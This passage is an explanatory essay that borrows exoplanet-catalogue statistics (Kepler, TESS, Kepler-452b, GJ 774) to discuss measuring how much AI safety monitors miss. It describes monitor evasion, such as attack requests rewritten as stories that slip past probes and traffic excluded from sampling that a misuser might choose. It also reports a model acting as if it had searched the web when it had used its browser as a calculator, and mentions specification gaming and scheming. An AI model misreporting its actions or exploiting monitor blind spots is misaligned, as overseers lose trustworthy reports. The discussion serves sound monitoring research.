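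DR25 partly shares this weakness, because the Kepler team used the same injected planets and simulated false alarms to tune the Robovetter and to measure its performance. The team later produced two more scrambled versions of the data, which were not part of the published analysis and could serve as a fresh test.

Comparing the results with Kepler's also tests how well the vetting catches astrophysical false positives, which inverted and scrambled data can't test. Kepler had traced 281 of the signals to a position away from the target star. ExoVetter's position test, using TESS's much larger pixels, identified 162 of them (58%) as off-target.

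This method works only for stars that a better telescope has already observed. Kepler's targets were mostly Sun-like stars and excluded many bright ones, and TESS usually observed Kepler's targets for about a month at a time. The results therefore apply best to faint stars and to planets with periods under 12 days.

### Correcting the number of planets

Once astronomers know a catalogue's errors, they can correct for them without knowing which candidates are wrong. They multiply the number of candidates by the reliability, to take out the false alarms, and divide by the completeness, to put back the missed planets:

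estimated number of transiting planets = *N*(candidates) × *R* / *C*

Here *C* covers both the search and the vetting. Dividing again by the chance that an orbit lines up with the telescope and by the number of stars gives the number of planets per star.

A few candidates can greatly change the estimate of how common a type of planet is, as an invented example shows. A survey watches 100,000 Sun-like stars and finds ten Earth-sized candidates on orbits of about a year. About one in 215 such planets transits, the search recovers 30% of those that do, and vetting keeps 77% of the planets recovered. Each real candidate therefore represents 215 / (0.30 × 0.77), or about 930 planets. If all ten are real, about 9% of the stars have such a planet. If half are noise, the figure is 4.7%, and if only one is real, it is 0.9%.

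In 2015, Burke and colleagues used Kepler data to estimate how many planets with a size and period within 20% of Earth's orbit Sun-like stars. Their estimate was 0.1 planets per star, with an allowed range of 0.01 to 2, and it changed tenfold when they varied the reliability of a few candidates. They used an earlier Kepler catalogue, for which nobody had measured reliability against false alarms.

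With DR25, Bryson and colleagues could include that measurement. They gave each candidate its own reliability, based on its orbital period and signal strength, instead of using one average for the whole catalogue. For stars like the Sun or somewhat cooler, they estimated 0.015 planets per star within 20% of Earth's size and orbital period, compared with 0.034 without the correction for reliability. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but both estimates come from the same data, so the drop is due to the correction rather than chance.

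Errors in measuring the stars also matter, because a transit shows a planet's size only relative to its star's. Bryson and colleagues found that using newer measurements of the stars from the Gaia satellite changed the same estimate by another factor of two.

Thompson and colleagues checked the correction by applying it to the weak, long-period candidates at different score cuts. A stricter cut leaves fewer candidates, with higher reliability and lower completeness. If reliability and completeness are both measured correctly, the corrected number of planets should be the same at every cut. It varied only by about its statistical uncertainty.

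The correction also requires astronomers to leave the catalogue's mistakes in place. DR25 rejected Kepler-62f, a confirmed planet with only four transits in the data, because one transit fell at the edge of a gap and another fell on a day that Skye had marked as suspect. Dividing by completeness already makes up for planets lost this way, so adding Kepler-62f back by hand would count it twice.

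## Measuring what an AI monitor misses

An AI company can adapt the astronomers' two controls by planting harmful cases to measure a monitor's completeness and running harmless traffic through it to measure false flags. It can also have a stronger reviewer read a random sample of real traffic, including items the monitor did not flag, much as Dallas and colleagues used Kepler's data to check detections from TESS. There are published examples of all three checks, but none combines them on a single live monitor.

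### Planting harmful cases

The closest match to Kepler's injected planets comes from Google, where Kramár and colleagues tested monitors on very long prompts by hiding requests for help with cyberattacks among whole code repositories. They placed each request at the start of the prompt, at the end, or just before the last repository. As a harmless control, they used ordinary coding requests padded with code in a similar way.

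A planted request should pass through the whole live cascade and reach reviewers who don't know it is a test, just as Kepler's artificial transits went through nearly every step of the processing. Anthropic's red team did this by accident when the nuclear classifier flagged the team's prompts. A company doing it on purpose would need a private register of planted cases to remove them from its statistics and make sure nobody reports a test to the police.

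Planted cases also have to be truly harmful. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attack requests as stories, which could have made some of them harmless, so they used another automated check to confirm that the answers were still harmful. *AutoMonitor-Bench* contains 1,505 pairs, each with a misbehaving and a harmless response to the same task. It counts a wrong answer as sycophancy only if the model first answered correctly, then switched after the prompt hinted at the wrong answer. For specification gaming, two experts had to agree on the label. These rules make the labels trustworthy but exclude ambiguous cases, so monitors probably do better on the benchmark than they would on real traffic.

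### Unknown kinds of misbehaviour

Once astronomers choose the sizes of the star and planet and the shape of the orbit, geometry largely determines the depth, length and shape of the dip in starlight during a transit. The Kepler team could therefore inject simulated transits across the whole range of sizes and periods it cared about, even though it did not know which planets existed. However, its tests did not cover planets that orbit a pair of stars.

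No theory lists the forms misbehaviour can take. *AutoMonitor-Bench* describes specification gaming as the hardest category to collect, partly because it is difficult to foresee which loopholes a model will find. Measured completeness therefore covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to plant.

Even for known kinds of misbehaviour, a monitor's measured completeness depends on the mixture of cases in the test set. Kramár and colleagues altered the same collection of short attack requests in two ways, and their selected probe missed 2.4% of those modified with published jailbreaks but 42% of those rewritten as stories. Its completeness would be 94% on a test set with nine jailbreaks for every story, but 62% if that ratio were reversed. Karne also found that Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of blunt requests but only 40% of indirect ones with the same intent. Astronomers avoid this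 dependence on the mixture by measuring completeness separately for each period and size of planet. AI companies could do the same for each kind of misbehaviour and each style of wording.

A developer can get some idea of how well a monitor detects unfamiliar misbehaviour by leaving one kind out of its training and testing it on that kind. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, for example, the small model trained only on insecure code missed most coding answers that gamed their specification. But people already knew about specification gaming, and misbehaviour that nobody has anticipated may be easier or harder to detect.

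### Harmless traffic

Ordinary traffic is almost all harmless, so companies have plenty of material for measuring false flags. Karne used 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 100 of them. A sample of that size is enough to measure a false-flag rate of 1%, but far too small to measure the rate for a whole cascade. The invented cascade in the first section wrongly flags 2.5 harmless conversations per million. A company would have to run 40 million harmless conversations through it to count 100 false flags, which would give the rate to within about 20%.

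At that scale, ordinary traffic contains enough harmful conversations to inflate the count of false flags. If one conversation in a million is harmful, the 40 million include 40 harmful ones. The cascade flags about 27 of these, so a company that treats every flag as false counts 127 false flags instead of 100. Someone has to review the flags and remove the real cases, much as the Kepler team removed binaries and stars with known planets from its simulated data.

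Artificial conversations avoid this problem. Kramár and colleagues generated harmless discussions of security that develop like a gradual attack but never turn malicious. Such a conversation should contain no attack, just as an upside-down light curve should contain no transits. However, somebody invented the conversation's misleading features, unlike the noise in an upside-down light curve.

### A stronger reviewer

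A random sample of real traffic can contain kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI drew turns uniformly from eligible ChatGPT conversations, so unflagged turns had the same chance of selection as flagged ones. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 categories of behaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models between August 2025 and March 2026. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the grader found extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies and made-up facts in 322.

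OpenAI collected these labels to test its predictions about new models, but a company could also use labels like these to score a monitor. At a rate of 4.6 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 32 cases of extremist content. If the live monitor had flagged 24 of them, its completeness for this category would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 89%.

This assumes the reviewer finds every harmful item. Suppose a sample contains 100 harmful items and the monitor catches 60. If the reviewer finds those 60 and only 20 others, the monitor's completeness appears to be 75% instead of 60%. Kepler was a good check on TESS because it had collected better data on the same stars. A stronger model used as the reviewer usually reads the same record as the monitor, so it may miss the same things. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends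 on the monitored model revealing its intent in its written reasoning.

Human experts aren't a perfect standard either. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The sample can also miss the traffic that matters most. OpenAI's sample excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, Enterprise accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and chats from users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Someone planning serious misuse would have good reason to choose one of these.

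In the same study, before looking at GPT-5.4's traffic, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than 0.00286% of replies. The audit found no new kinds. To set the threshold, they assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that an audit of about 700,000 replies would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind occurring at the threshold rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The chance of missing at least one of ten such kinds is therefore at most 5%.

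The threshold depends heavily on how many examples the audit needs to notice a new pattern. If it needed 50 instead of ten, the threshold would rise to about 0.01%. The only evidence of the audit's sensitivity comes from calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. In hindsight, an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found this before release. But calculator hacking occurred in 0.035% of replies in GPT-5.4's traffic, 12 times the ten-example threshold, so the case is little evidence of how well the audit detects behaviour near the threshold.

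### Sampling where harm is more likely

Random samples work for behaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 replies, but not for behaviour that occurs once in a million. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and reviewers can read 10,000 conversations a day. A random sample will contain a harmful conversation on about one day in 100. The estimated number of harmful conversations will be 10,000 on that day and zero on the other 99.

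Reviewers find more if they sample heavily where the monitor's scores are high. To keep the estimate correct on average, they then give each harmful item a weight that makes up for its chance of selection. If π is the chance that an item enters the sample,

estimated number of harmful items = sum of 1/π over all harmful items found

A harmful item counts once if it comes from a group that reviewers read completely, and 400 times if it comes from a group where they read only one item in 400. This weighting works even if the scores are inaccurate, but every item must have some chance of being selected.

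The table applies this to the invented cascade. Reviewers read everything that reached the last stage and divide their remaining time between the two groups that earlier stages dropped.

| Group | Conversations | Harmful | Read | Harmful ones found, on average | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all three stages | 318 | 68 | 318 | 68 | 1 |
| Dropped at stage three | 4,767 | 17 | 4,767 | 17 | 1 |
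| Dropped at stage two | 995,000 | 10 | 2,500 | 0.02 | 398 |
| Dropped at stage one | 99 million | 5 | 2,415 | 0.0001 | 41,000 |

With the same 10,000 readings, reviewers now find about 85 harmful conversations a day and learn that stage three kept 68 of them, a completeness of 80%. But they will rarely see the 15 that the first two stages dropped. If they read 2,415 of the conversations dropped at stage one and find nothing harmful, that group could still contain as many as 123,000 harmful ones, at 95% confidence. Companies therefore have to rely mainly on planted cases to measure what the first stage misses.

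*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) measures how much labelling such methods save. Its method divides items into groups and then favours the items most likely to be errors within each group. For a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate as precise as about 900 random ones. On a small breast-cancer dataset, the scores were a poor guide to the errors, so favouring suspicious items without grouping them was slightly worse than random sampling. Grouping corrected this. The rarest errors tested occurred in 0.44% of items, still thousands of times more often than one in a million.

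Pinterest uses weighted sampling on live traffic to estimate what share of each day's views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Content that is popular or has a high risk score is more likely to be sampled, and a language model labels the sampled content. According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest does not use the scores as labels or to exclude content from sampling, so its estimates remain comparable when it changes its enforcement thresholds. The company has run the system daily for over a year.

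### When nothing turns up

Sometimes a company follows up every flag and confirms no harmful event at all. With *N* monitored items, a base rate *b* and a completeness *C*, it should expect *CbN* confirmed events. The chance of seeing none is about e^(−*CbN*), which falls to 5% when *CbN* is 3. The 95% upper bound on the base rate is therefore

*b* = 3 / (*C* × *N*)

For 10 million items and 60% completeness, this is 3 / (0.6 × 10 million), or one in 2 million. On a service with 100 million items a day, that would still allow 50 harmful events a day.

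The bound applies only to misbehaviour that the monitor can detect. If the monitor catches 1% of the cases of some kind of misbehaviour, the same result gives a bound of only one in 33,000, and if it catches none, there is no bound. OpenAI's five months without a top-severity alert therefore put no upper limit on the rate of scheming unless OpenAI knows what share of it the monitor would catch.

Uncertainty about completeness also loosens the bound. If the 60% comes from catching 18 of 30 planted cases, the true figure could be as low as 41%, which would loosen the bound to one in 1.4 million. It would loosen further if reviewers dismissed correct flags.

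The formula also assumes that each item is an independent chance for something to go wrong. This is doubtful for agents that share instructions, because one badly worded instruction can make thousands of them misbehave on the same day. Ten million items from a quiet period may therefore represent far fewer independent tests.

### Correcting a noisy flag rate

When there are too many flags to follow up, a company can still estimate the base rate from the flag rate. With *F* for the false-flag rate,

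flag rate = *C* × *b* + *F* × (1 − *b*)

Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (flag rate − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

This formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978 and is well known in epidemiology. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. Kepler's correction for the number of planets follows the same logic.

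Suppose a monitor flags 0.12% of traffic, with a completeness of 80% and a false-flag rate of 0.10%. The estimated true rate is then 0.02 / 79.9, or 0.025%. If the false-flag rate is really 0.11%, the estimate falls by half, to about 0.0125%. The estimate is zero if the false-flag rate is 0.12%, and negative if it is higher.

Measuring the false-flag rate precisely enough is hard. A test on 10,000 harmless items would give a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between the flag rate and the false-flag rate. Determining the true rate to within 10% would take about 10 million harmless items, even if completeness were known exactly.

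The mix of live traffic also has to stay almost the same as in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flags security questions much more often than coding requests. If security questions grew from 1% to 1.1% of harmless traffic, its overall false-flag rate would rise by 0.014 percentage points. In the example, a company unaware of a rise of that size would mistake the extra flags for real harm, and its estimate would rise from 0.025% to about 0.04%.

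*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when completeness is not much higher than the false-flag rate, dividing by the small difference *C* − *F* magnifies every calibration error. On Karne's indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 had a completeness of 15% and a false-flag rate of 1%, so an error in the false-flag rate would be about seven times as large in the final estimate. Using one calibration to compare two models can also mislead, because the judge may make different mistakes on each model's answers.

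In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers, and that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

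OpenAI adds that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases, but gives no error rates. If its figure of 0.01% of messages for psychosis or mania were an uncorrected flag rate, a false-flag rate of 0.005% would account for half of it. Because these events are rare, OpenAI also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations. Those tests show whether replies are improving, but their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

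### Forecasting from small tests

A company may test a model on thousands of queries before releasing it, but users will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to extrapolate from test results to deployment. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so even a query it nearly always refuses may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It helps in estimating risk even if the test produces no harmful answer.

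The forecast uses the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. If *p* is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, −log₁₀ *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In an invented example, one test query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴, so −log₁₀ *p* shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend continues, the probability is about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

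Jones and colleagues tested this on queries seeking instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

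Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they can make an unsafe model look ready for release. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that lets evaluators penalise underestimates more heavily and still works when a method wrongly predicts a probability of zero.

The original experiments only simulated deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the tests, with queries from the same source. To save computation, most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

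Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the probability of any harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model would need. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. Sampling heavily at high monitor scores uses the same idea. Their method requires access to the model's weights, and a language model still has to judge which answers are harmful.

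Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. Innocent rewording also had large effects. For one query about spreading xenophobia, the worst of 25 rewordings raised the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

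Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded queries to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, with good results. But all the rewordings came from the same 309 queries and were split at random, so almost every query in the 70% had other versions in the 30%. The test therefore did not measure how well the forecast handles a new kind of query.

The forecast of Jones and colleagues did less well on real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to WildChat prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 63 (1.8 orders of magnitude), although the deployment set was only about eight times larger than the test set.

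They identify two reasons why a forecast can be too low. The highest risks may grow faster than the fitted line, or deployment may include a rare kind of input that the test lacks. In the second case, no forecasting method can succeed if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on the rare ones. Planted cases have the same weakness. The problem may have affected Jones and colleagues less because they generated their queries for each substance from a single instruction, which probably made the queries more alike than real users' prompts.

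Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to predict. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model has to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple simulated world with rare traps. The approach is still unproven for the varied failures of a deployed assistant.

OpenAI bases its forecasts on real conversations instead. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. When the rate of a category of prohibited content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the predicted rates were no more accurate on average than assuming no change.

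The largest error was for calculator hacking, which occurred 21 times as often as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Simulation is still unlikely to catch very rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest simulating more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the uneven sample. They add that this would not be enough if a new model's abilities create failures that old conversations rarely trigger.

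## Giving each surviving candidate a probability

Reliability describes a group of candidates, so astronomers may know that half of a group is real without knowing which half. To judge a single candidate, they calculate its false positive probability (FPP), the probability that it is not a planet orbiting the target star. If the FPP is low enough, they accept the candidate as a planet without measuring its mass. This method, called statistical validation, accounts for most of Kepler's confirmed planets.

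### The calculation

Astronomers first list the arrangements that could cause the observed dip. Besides a planet crossing the target star, the list usually includes a companion star that eclipses the target, an eclipsing pair behind it, and a planet or eclipsing pair on a neighbouring star. Each explanation *j* gets a prior probability, P(*j*), based on how common such stars and planets are and how often their orbits line up with the telescope. Astronomers then model the dip that each explanation would produce and work out how probable this would make the actual data, P(data | *j*). Bayes' rule combines the two:

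P(*j* | data) = P(*j*) × P(data | *j*) / Σₖ P(*k*) × P(data | *k*)

The sum includes every explanation on the list, so the resulting probabilities always add up to 1. The false positive probability (FPP) is the total for every explanation except a planet orbiting the target star.

Suppose that among a million stars like the target, 500 have a planet that would cause such a dip and 50 have an eclipsing pair of stars that would. If both explanations fit the data equally well, the false positive probability (FPP) is 50/550, or 9%. If the dip has a flat bottom that makes the data ten times as probable under the planet explanation, the FPP falls to 50/5,050, or 1%.

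An FPP of 1% is also the customary threshold for confirming a planet. In *Kepler's Earth-like Planets Should Not Be Confirmed Without Independent Detection*, Mullally, Thompson and colleagues (2018) trace it to a 2012 paper by Lissauer and colleagues. Mullally and colleagues call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, but know of no one who has claimed to confirm a transiting planet with less confidence.

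### Adding colour

TRICERATOPS, a program that many astronomers use for TESS candidates, makes this calculation for the target and the stars around it. It also gives a nearby false positive probability, the part of the FPP that comes from known neighbouring stars. In *Validation of TESS Planet Candidates with Multi-Color Transit Photometry and TRICERATOPS+*, Gomez Barrientos, Greklek-McKeon and colleagues (2025) validate a planet only if its FPP is below 1.5% and its nearby FPP is below 0.1%.

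They extended the program to use light curves in several colours. A planet blocks almost the same fraction of its star's light at every wavelength, but an eclipse of a blended star of another colour dims the combined light by a fraction that varies with wavelength. If a faint red star supplies 1% of the combined visible light and 3% of the infrared, an eclipse that halves its brightness dims the combined light by 0.5% in the visible and 1.5% in the infrared.

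Gomez Barrientos and colleagues observed most of their 14 candidates in the near infrared with the 200-inch Hale Telescope, using spare time on nights meant for other targets. They combined the results with TESS data, sharp images and light curves from other telescopes, and validated six planets.

### Learning from simulated planets

A program called RAVEN uses machine learning for the same task. Its developers simulated planets and seven kinds of astrophysical false positive, added them to real TESS light curves, and trained classifiers to distinguish planets from each kind. For an eighth comparison, they used randomly chosen real detections, most of which are noise or variable stars.

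The classifiers learned from equal numbers of planets and false positives, so their scores don't reflect how common each is. RAVEN therefore combines each score with a prior that covers how often the arrangement occurs, how likely the survey is to detect it, and whether the dip seems to come from the target's position. The final probability is the lowest of the seven results, not a total over all false positives. A candidate with exactly 99% against each of the seven would have a combined probability of about 93% (odds of 99 to 7), so this rule can be looser than an FPP threshold of 1%.

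Lafarga, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN*, applied the program to 2.26 million stars.

| Stage | Signals left |
|---|---|
| Search | 5,664,552 |
| Score of at least 0.9 against noise and variability | 14,815 |
| Probability of at least 0.9 against each astrophysical false positive | 3,899 |
| Further checks | 2,170 |
| Validated | 143 |

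Of the 143 validated planets, 118 were newly validated, and more than 2,000 vetted candidates have not been validated. Some unvalidated candidates have high probabilities but are more than eight times as wide as Earth, which makes them hard to tell from small stars.

Probabilities so close to the threshold can easily fall below it. When Lafarga and colleagues recalculated them with slightly more precise orbits, 77 of 220 candidates dropped below 99%. They advise other astronomers not to treat validated planets like planets with measured masses.

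They also could not give noise and stellar variability a prior, because nobody knows how often these produce such signals. The probability that a candidate is a planet rather than one of these therefore depends on the classifier's score alone. If 0.1% of several million noise signals passed the first cut, they would make up more than a third of the 14,815 signals that remained, although later checks would remove many of them.

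### The missing explanation

TRICERATOPS does not include noise among the possible causes of a dip. The probabilities it assigns to real eclipses and transits add up to 1, so even a dip caused by noise gets some probability of being a planet. Feliz and colleagues used it to select their 262 candidates, many of which are probably noise.

The best-known dispute over this omission concerns Kepler-452b, a possible planet about 1.6 times as wide as Earth on an orbit of about a year around a Sun-like star. *Discovery and Validation of Kepler-452b* (Jenkins, Twicken and colleagues, 2015) announced it with 99.76% confidence. The calculation considered eclipsing binaries as the only alternative to a planet.

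Mullally and colleagues also accounted for false alarms. Among Kepler's detections with periods of 200 to 500 days and an MES below 10, the Robovetter rejected 3,274 as noise and kept 67 as candidates. It let through 1.7% of simulated false alarms in this range, so about 56 of the 67 were probably false alarms too. That leaves 11 real ones, or 16%. The result is very sensitive to the Robovetter's measured effectiveness, which is the share of simulated false alarms it rejects. The same calculation gives about 41% if the effectiveness is 98.8%, as Thompson and colleagues report for this range, instead of 98.3%. That is close to the 37% they published.

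Mullally and colleagues then tried comparing Kepler-452b with more favourable groups of candidates.

| Weak candidates with periods of 200 to 500 days | Reliability against false alarms |
|---|---|
| All | 16% |
| Sun-like stars only | about 50% |
| Sun-like stars, without periods of 360 to 380 days | 54% |
| Sun-like stars, with a Robovetter score at least as high as Kepler-452b's | 92% |

The last group is the fairest comparison, but it contains only nine candidates. If one more or one fewer simulated false alarm had passed, the 92% figure would have changed by eight points.

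A complete calculation has to combine both kinds of error. If *R* is a candidate's reliability against false alarms, and its FPP covers only real eclipses and transits,

P(planet on the target star) = *R* × (1 − FPP)

For Kepler-452b, this gives 0.92 × 0.9976, or about 92%, at best. No candidate's probability can reach 99% unless *R* is at least 99%, however thoroughly astronomers rule out binaries.

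Mullally and colleagues argue only that Kepler-452b should go back to being a candidate, and their objection does not show that it is noise. Nor does it directly affect most validated Kepler planets, whose signals are stronger. *Kepler-62f* (2019) defends another small planet that DR25 had rejected, arguing that the noise tests had misclassified some of its dips. It describes the signal as strong, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 12, but accepts that the statistical estimate fails if random noise could plausibly have caused the signal, because the calculation doesn't include noise. Astronomers therefore observed the star with the Hubble Space Telescope in December 2017 to check the transits.

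The doubts also apply to other single planets with weak signals, such as Kepler-441b and Kepler-443b, whose probability of being planets may fall below 99% once the calculation allows for noise and for variations in data processing. *Exoplanet transit search at the detection limit* (2026) compares individual dips with templates of known glitches. It finds that a large proportion of Kepler's weak, long-period candidates, including some Earth-like ones, are likely false alarms.

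Researchers can measure the missing term for individual signals. In *An Independent Search for Small Long-period Planets in Kepler Data I*, Ivashtenko and Zackay (2025) rearranged the data and injected planets for each detection to calculate the probability that a real planet had caused it. They found about 50 signals with a high probability of being planets.

### A second candidate on the same star

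Finding a second candidate around the same star makes both more likely to be planets. Planets often occur together, while an unrelated eclipsing binary should be no more likely to lie behind a star with a planet than behind any other star.

Suppose a survey of 160,000 stars finds 4,000 candidates, of which 400 are false positives scattered at random, so each star has a one in 400 chance of a false positive. The other 3,600 candidates are real planets orbiting 2,900 stars, and 500 of those stars have several detected planets, 1,200 in all. About seven of the 2,900 stars will also have a false positive, and roughly one more false positive will share a star with another false positive. So only about eight of the roughly 1,200 candidates that share a star with another candidate are false, which is less than 1%, compared with 10% of all candidates.

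In 2014, Rowe and colleagues used this argument to validate 851 planets. RAVEN does not use it, and its simulations contained only single planets. It gave confirmed planets in multi-planet systems an average probability of 0.68, compared with 0.78 for all confirmed planets tested.

The argument fails if false detections cluster. Mullally and colleagues point out that instrumental false alarms concentrate in certain parts of the detector and around certain types of star, so some stars are much more likely than others to have several. If all 400 false positives in the example fell on a tenth of the stars, pairs of false positives would be ten times as common.

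### Two stars in one pixel

A candidate can also have a high FPP even when it is almost certainly a planet. GJ 774 is a pair of red dwarf stars 42 light-years away and 17.6 arcseconds apart in the sky, less than the width of one TESS pixel. *A sub-Earth-sized TESS planet candidate in the nearby M-dwarf binary GJ 774* (Tripp, 2026) reports a dip in brightness of 365 parts per million every 4.2 days. If the planet orbits the brighter star, GJ 774 A, it is about 0.7 times as wide as Earth. An AI agent did the search, the analysis and the writing. Tripp, a software engineer with no training in astronomy, has not checked the calculations but has published the code and data.

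Noise is unlikely to explain the signal. None of 100 scrambled light curves produced as strong a signal, which puts the false-alarm probability below 3% at 95% confidence. This limit doesn't account for the agent having picked the signal from 38,746 detections, but later data provide a separate test. The timing of the dips from 2019 to 2023 gave predicted times for dips in 2026, and the star dimmed by 304 parts per million at those times. None of 100,000 versions of the 2026 data with shifted timing had as deep a dip. Even after allowing for all 379 detections that passed the agent's first cuts, the probability of a chance match is below 1.2%, or about 5% with another method of measuring the brightness.

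The FPP is nevertheless 0.26, as TRICERATOPS calculates it.

| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Planet on GJ 774 A | 52.6% |
| Planet on A, with extra light from a background star | 16.4% |
| Planet on A, with extra light from an unseen companion | 4.9% |
| Planet on an unseen companion of A | 4.3% |
| Planet on GJ 774 B | 21.4% |
| Any eclipsing binary | 0.5% |

The last three rows add up to the FPP. Planets of some kind account for 99.5% of the total, but a planet on B counts as a false positive because A is the target. Multiplying or dividing the prior for each group of explanations by three moves the FPP between 0.08 and 0.55, mostly because nobody knows exactly how often stars like A and B have planets.

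The depth of the dip in each star's own light favours A as the host. B is about a third as bright as A, so a planet orbiting B would have to dim it by 1,089 parts per million (ppm) to explain the combined dip. The measured dimming is 109 ± 115 ppm for B and 281 ± 50 ppm for A. But in the 2026 data alone, about 40% of the missing light seems to come from B's position, and Tripp has no explanation for this. Depending on the data and method, the probability that A is the host ranges from 59% to 97%. Even the most favourable of these analyses gives an FPP of 6% to 8%, so Tripp does not claim to have validated the planet.

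A sharp image showing no companions near A would leave the FPP at about 27%, because most of the doubt concerns B. Listing the explanations separately shows which observation would help.

### A probability for an AI flag

A company could calculate the probability that a flag is real in the same way, though this application is an inference. It would need a list of innocent explanations, a prior probability for each, estimated from real traffic, and evidence that fits some explanations better than others.

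In an invented example, a monitor flags a user who asks an agent to scan a company's network. Reviewers know from earlier investigations how often each possible explanation for such a flag was correct. The user then asks the agent to erase its logs.

| Explanation | Share of similar flags | Chance of asking to erase logs | Probability after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised security work | 60% | 5% | 36% |
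| Monitor misread a harmless task | 30% | 1% | 4% |
| AI company's own test | 9% | 50% | 54% |
| Real attack | 1% | 60% | 7% |

The request makes an attack seven times as likely, but the most likely explanation is now a test by the company's staff, which a register of tests would make easy to check. If the company had left its tests off the list of possible explanations, it would have put the probability of an attack at 15% instead of 7%. The list also has to include mistakes by the monitor, which correspond to the noise that was missing from the calculation for Kepler-452b.

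Priors for AI traffic are probably less certain than those for planets, because security work is common on some user accounts and rare on others, and the mix can change within days. The GJ 774 example suggests reporting a range of probabilities, calculated from a range of plausible priors, rather than a single number.

A monitor's raw score needs the same correction as RAVEN's classifiers. If the monitor learned from a different mix of harmful and harmless examples than it sees in use,

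corrected odds = odds from the score × odds of harm in traffic / odds of harm in training

A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If half the training examples were harmful but only one in a million live conversations is, the corrected probability is about one in 10,000.

### Checking the scores against outcomes

This correction works only if the score was calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the items scored 0.9 in the training mix were real. Evidence from 2026 suggests that one conversion from score to probability will not suit all traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash falsely flags harmless security questions far more often than harmless coding requests. If attacks were equally common and equally easy to catch in both kinds of traffic, the odds of a flag being right would be 47 times lower for security questions.

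The *StepShield* judge's higher false-flag rate on its second set of clean trajectories would likewise divide the odds that a flag is correct by 6.5. These are error rates at a fixed threshold, so they test calibration only indirectly. The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) doesn't solve the problem either, because it adjusts an average over many items and leaves individual scores unchanged.

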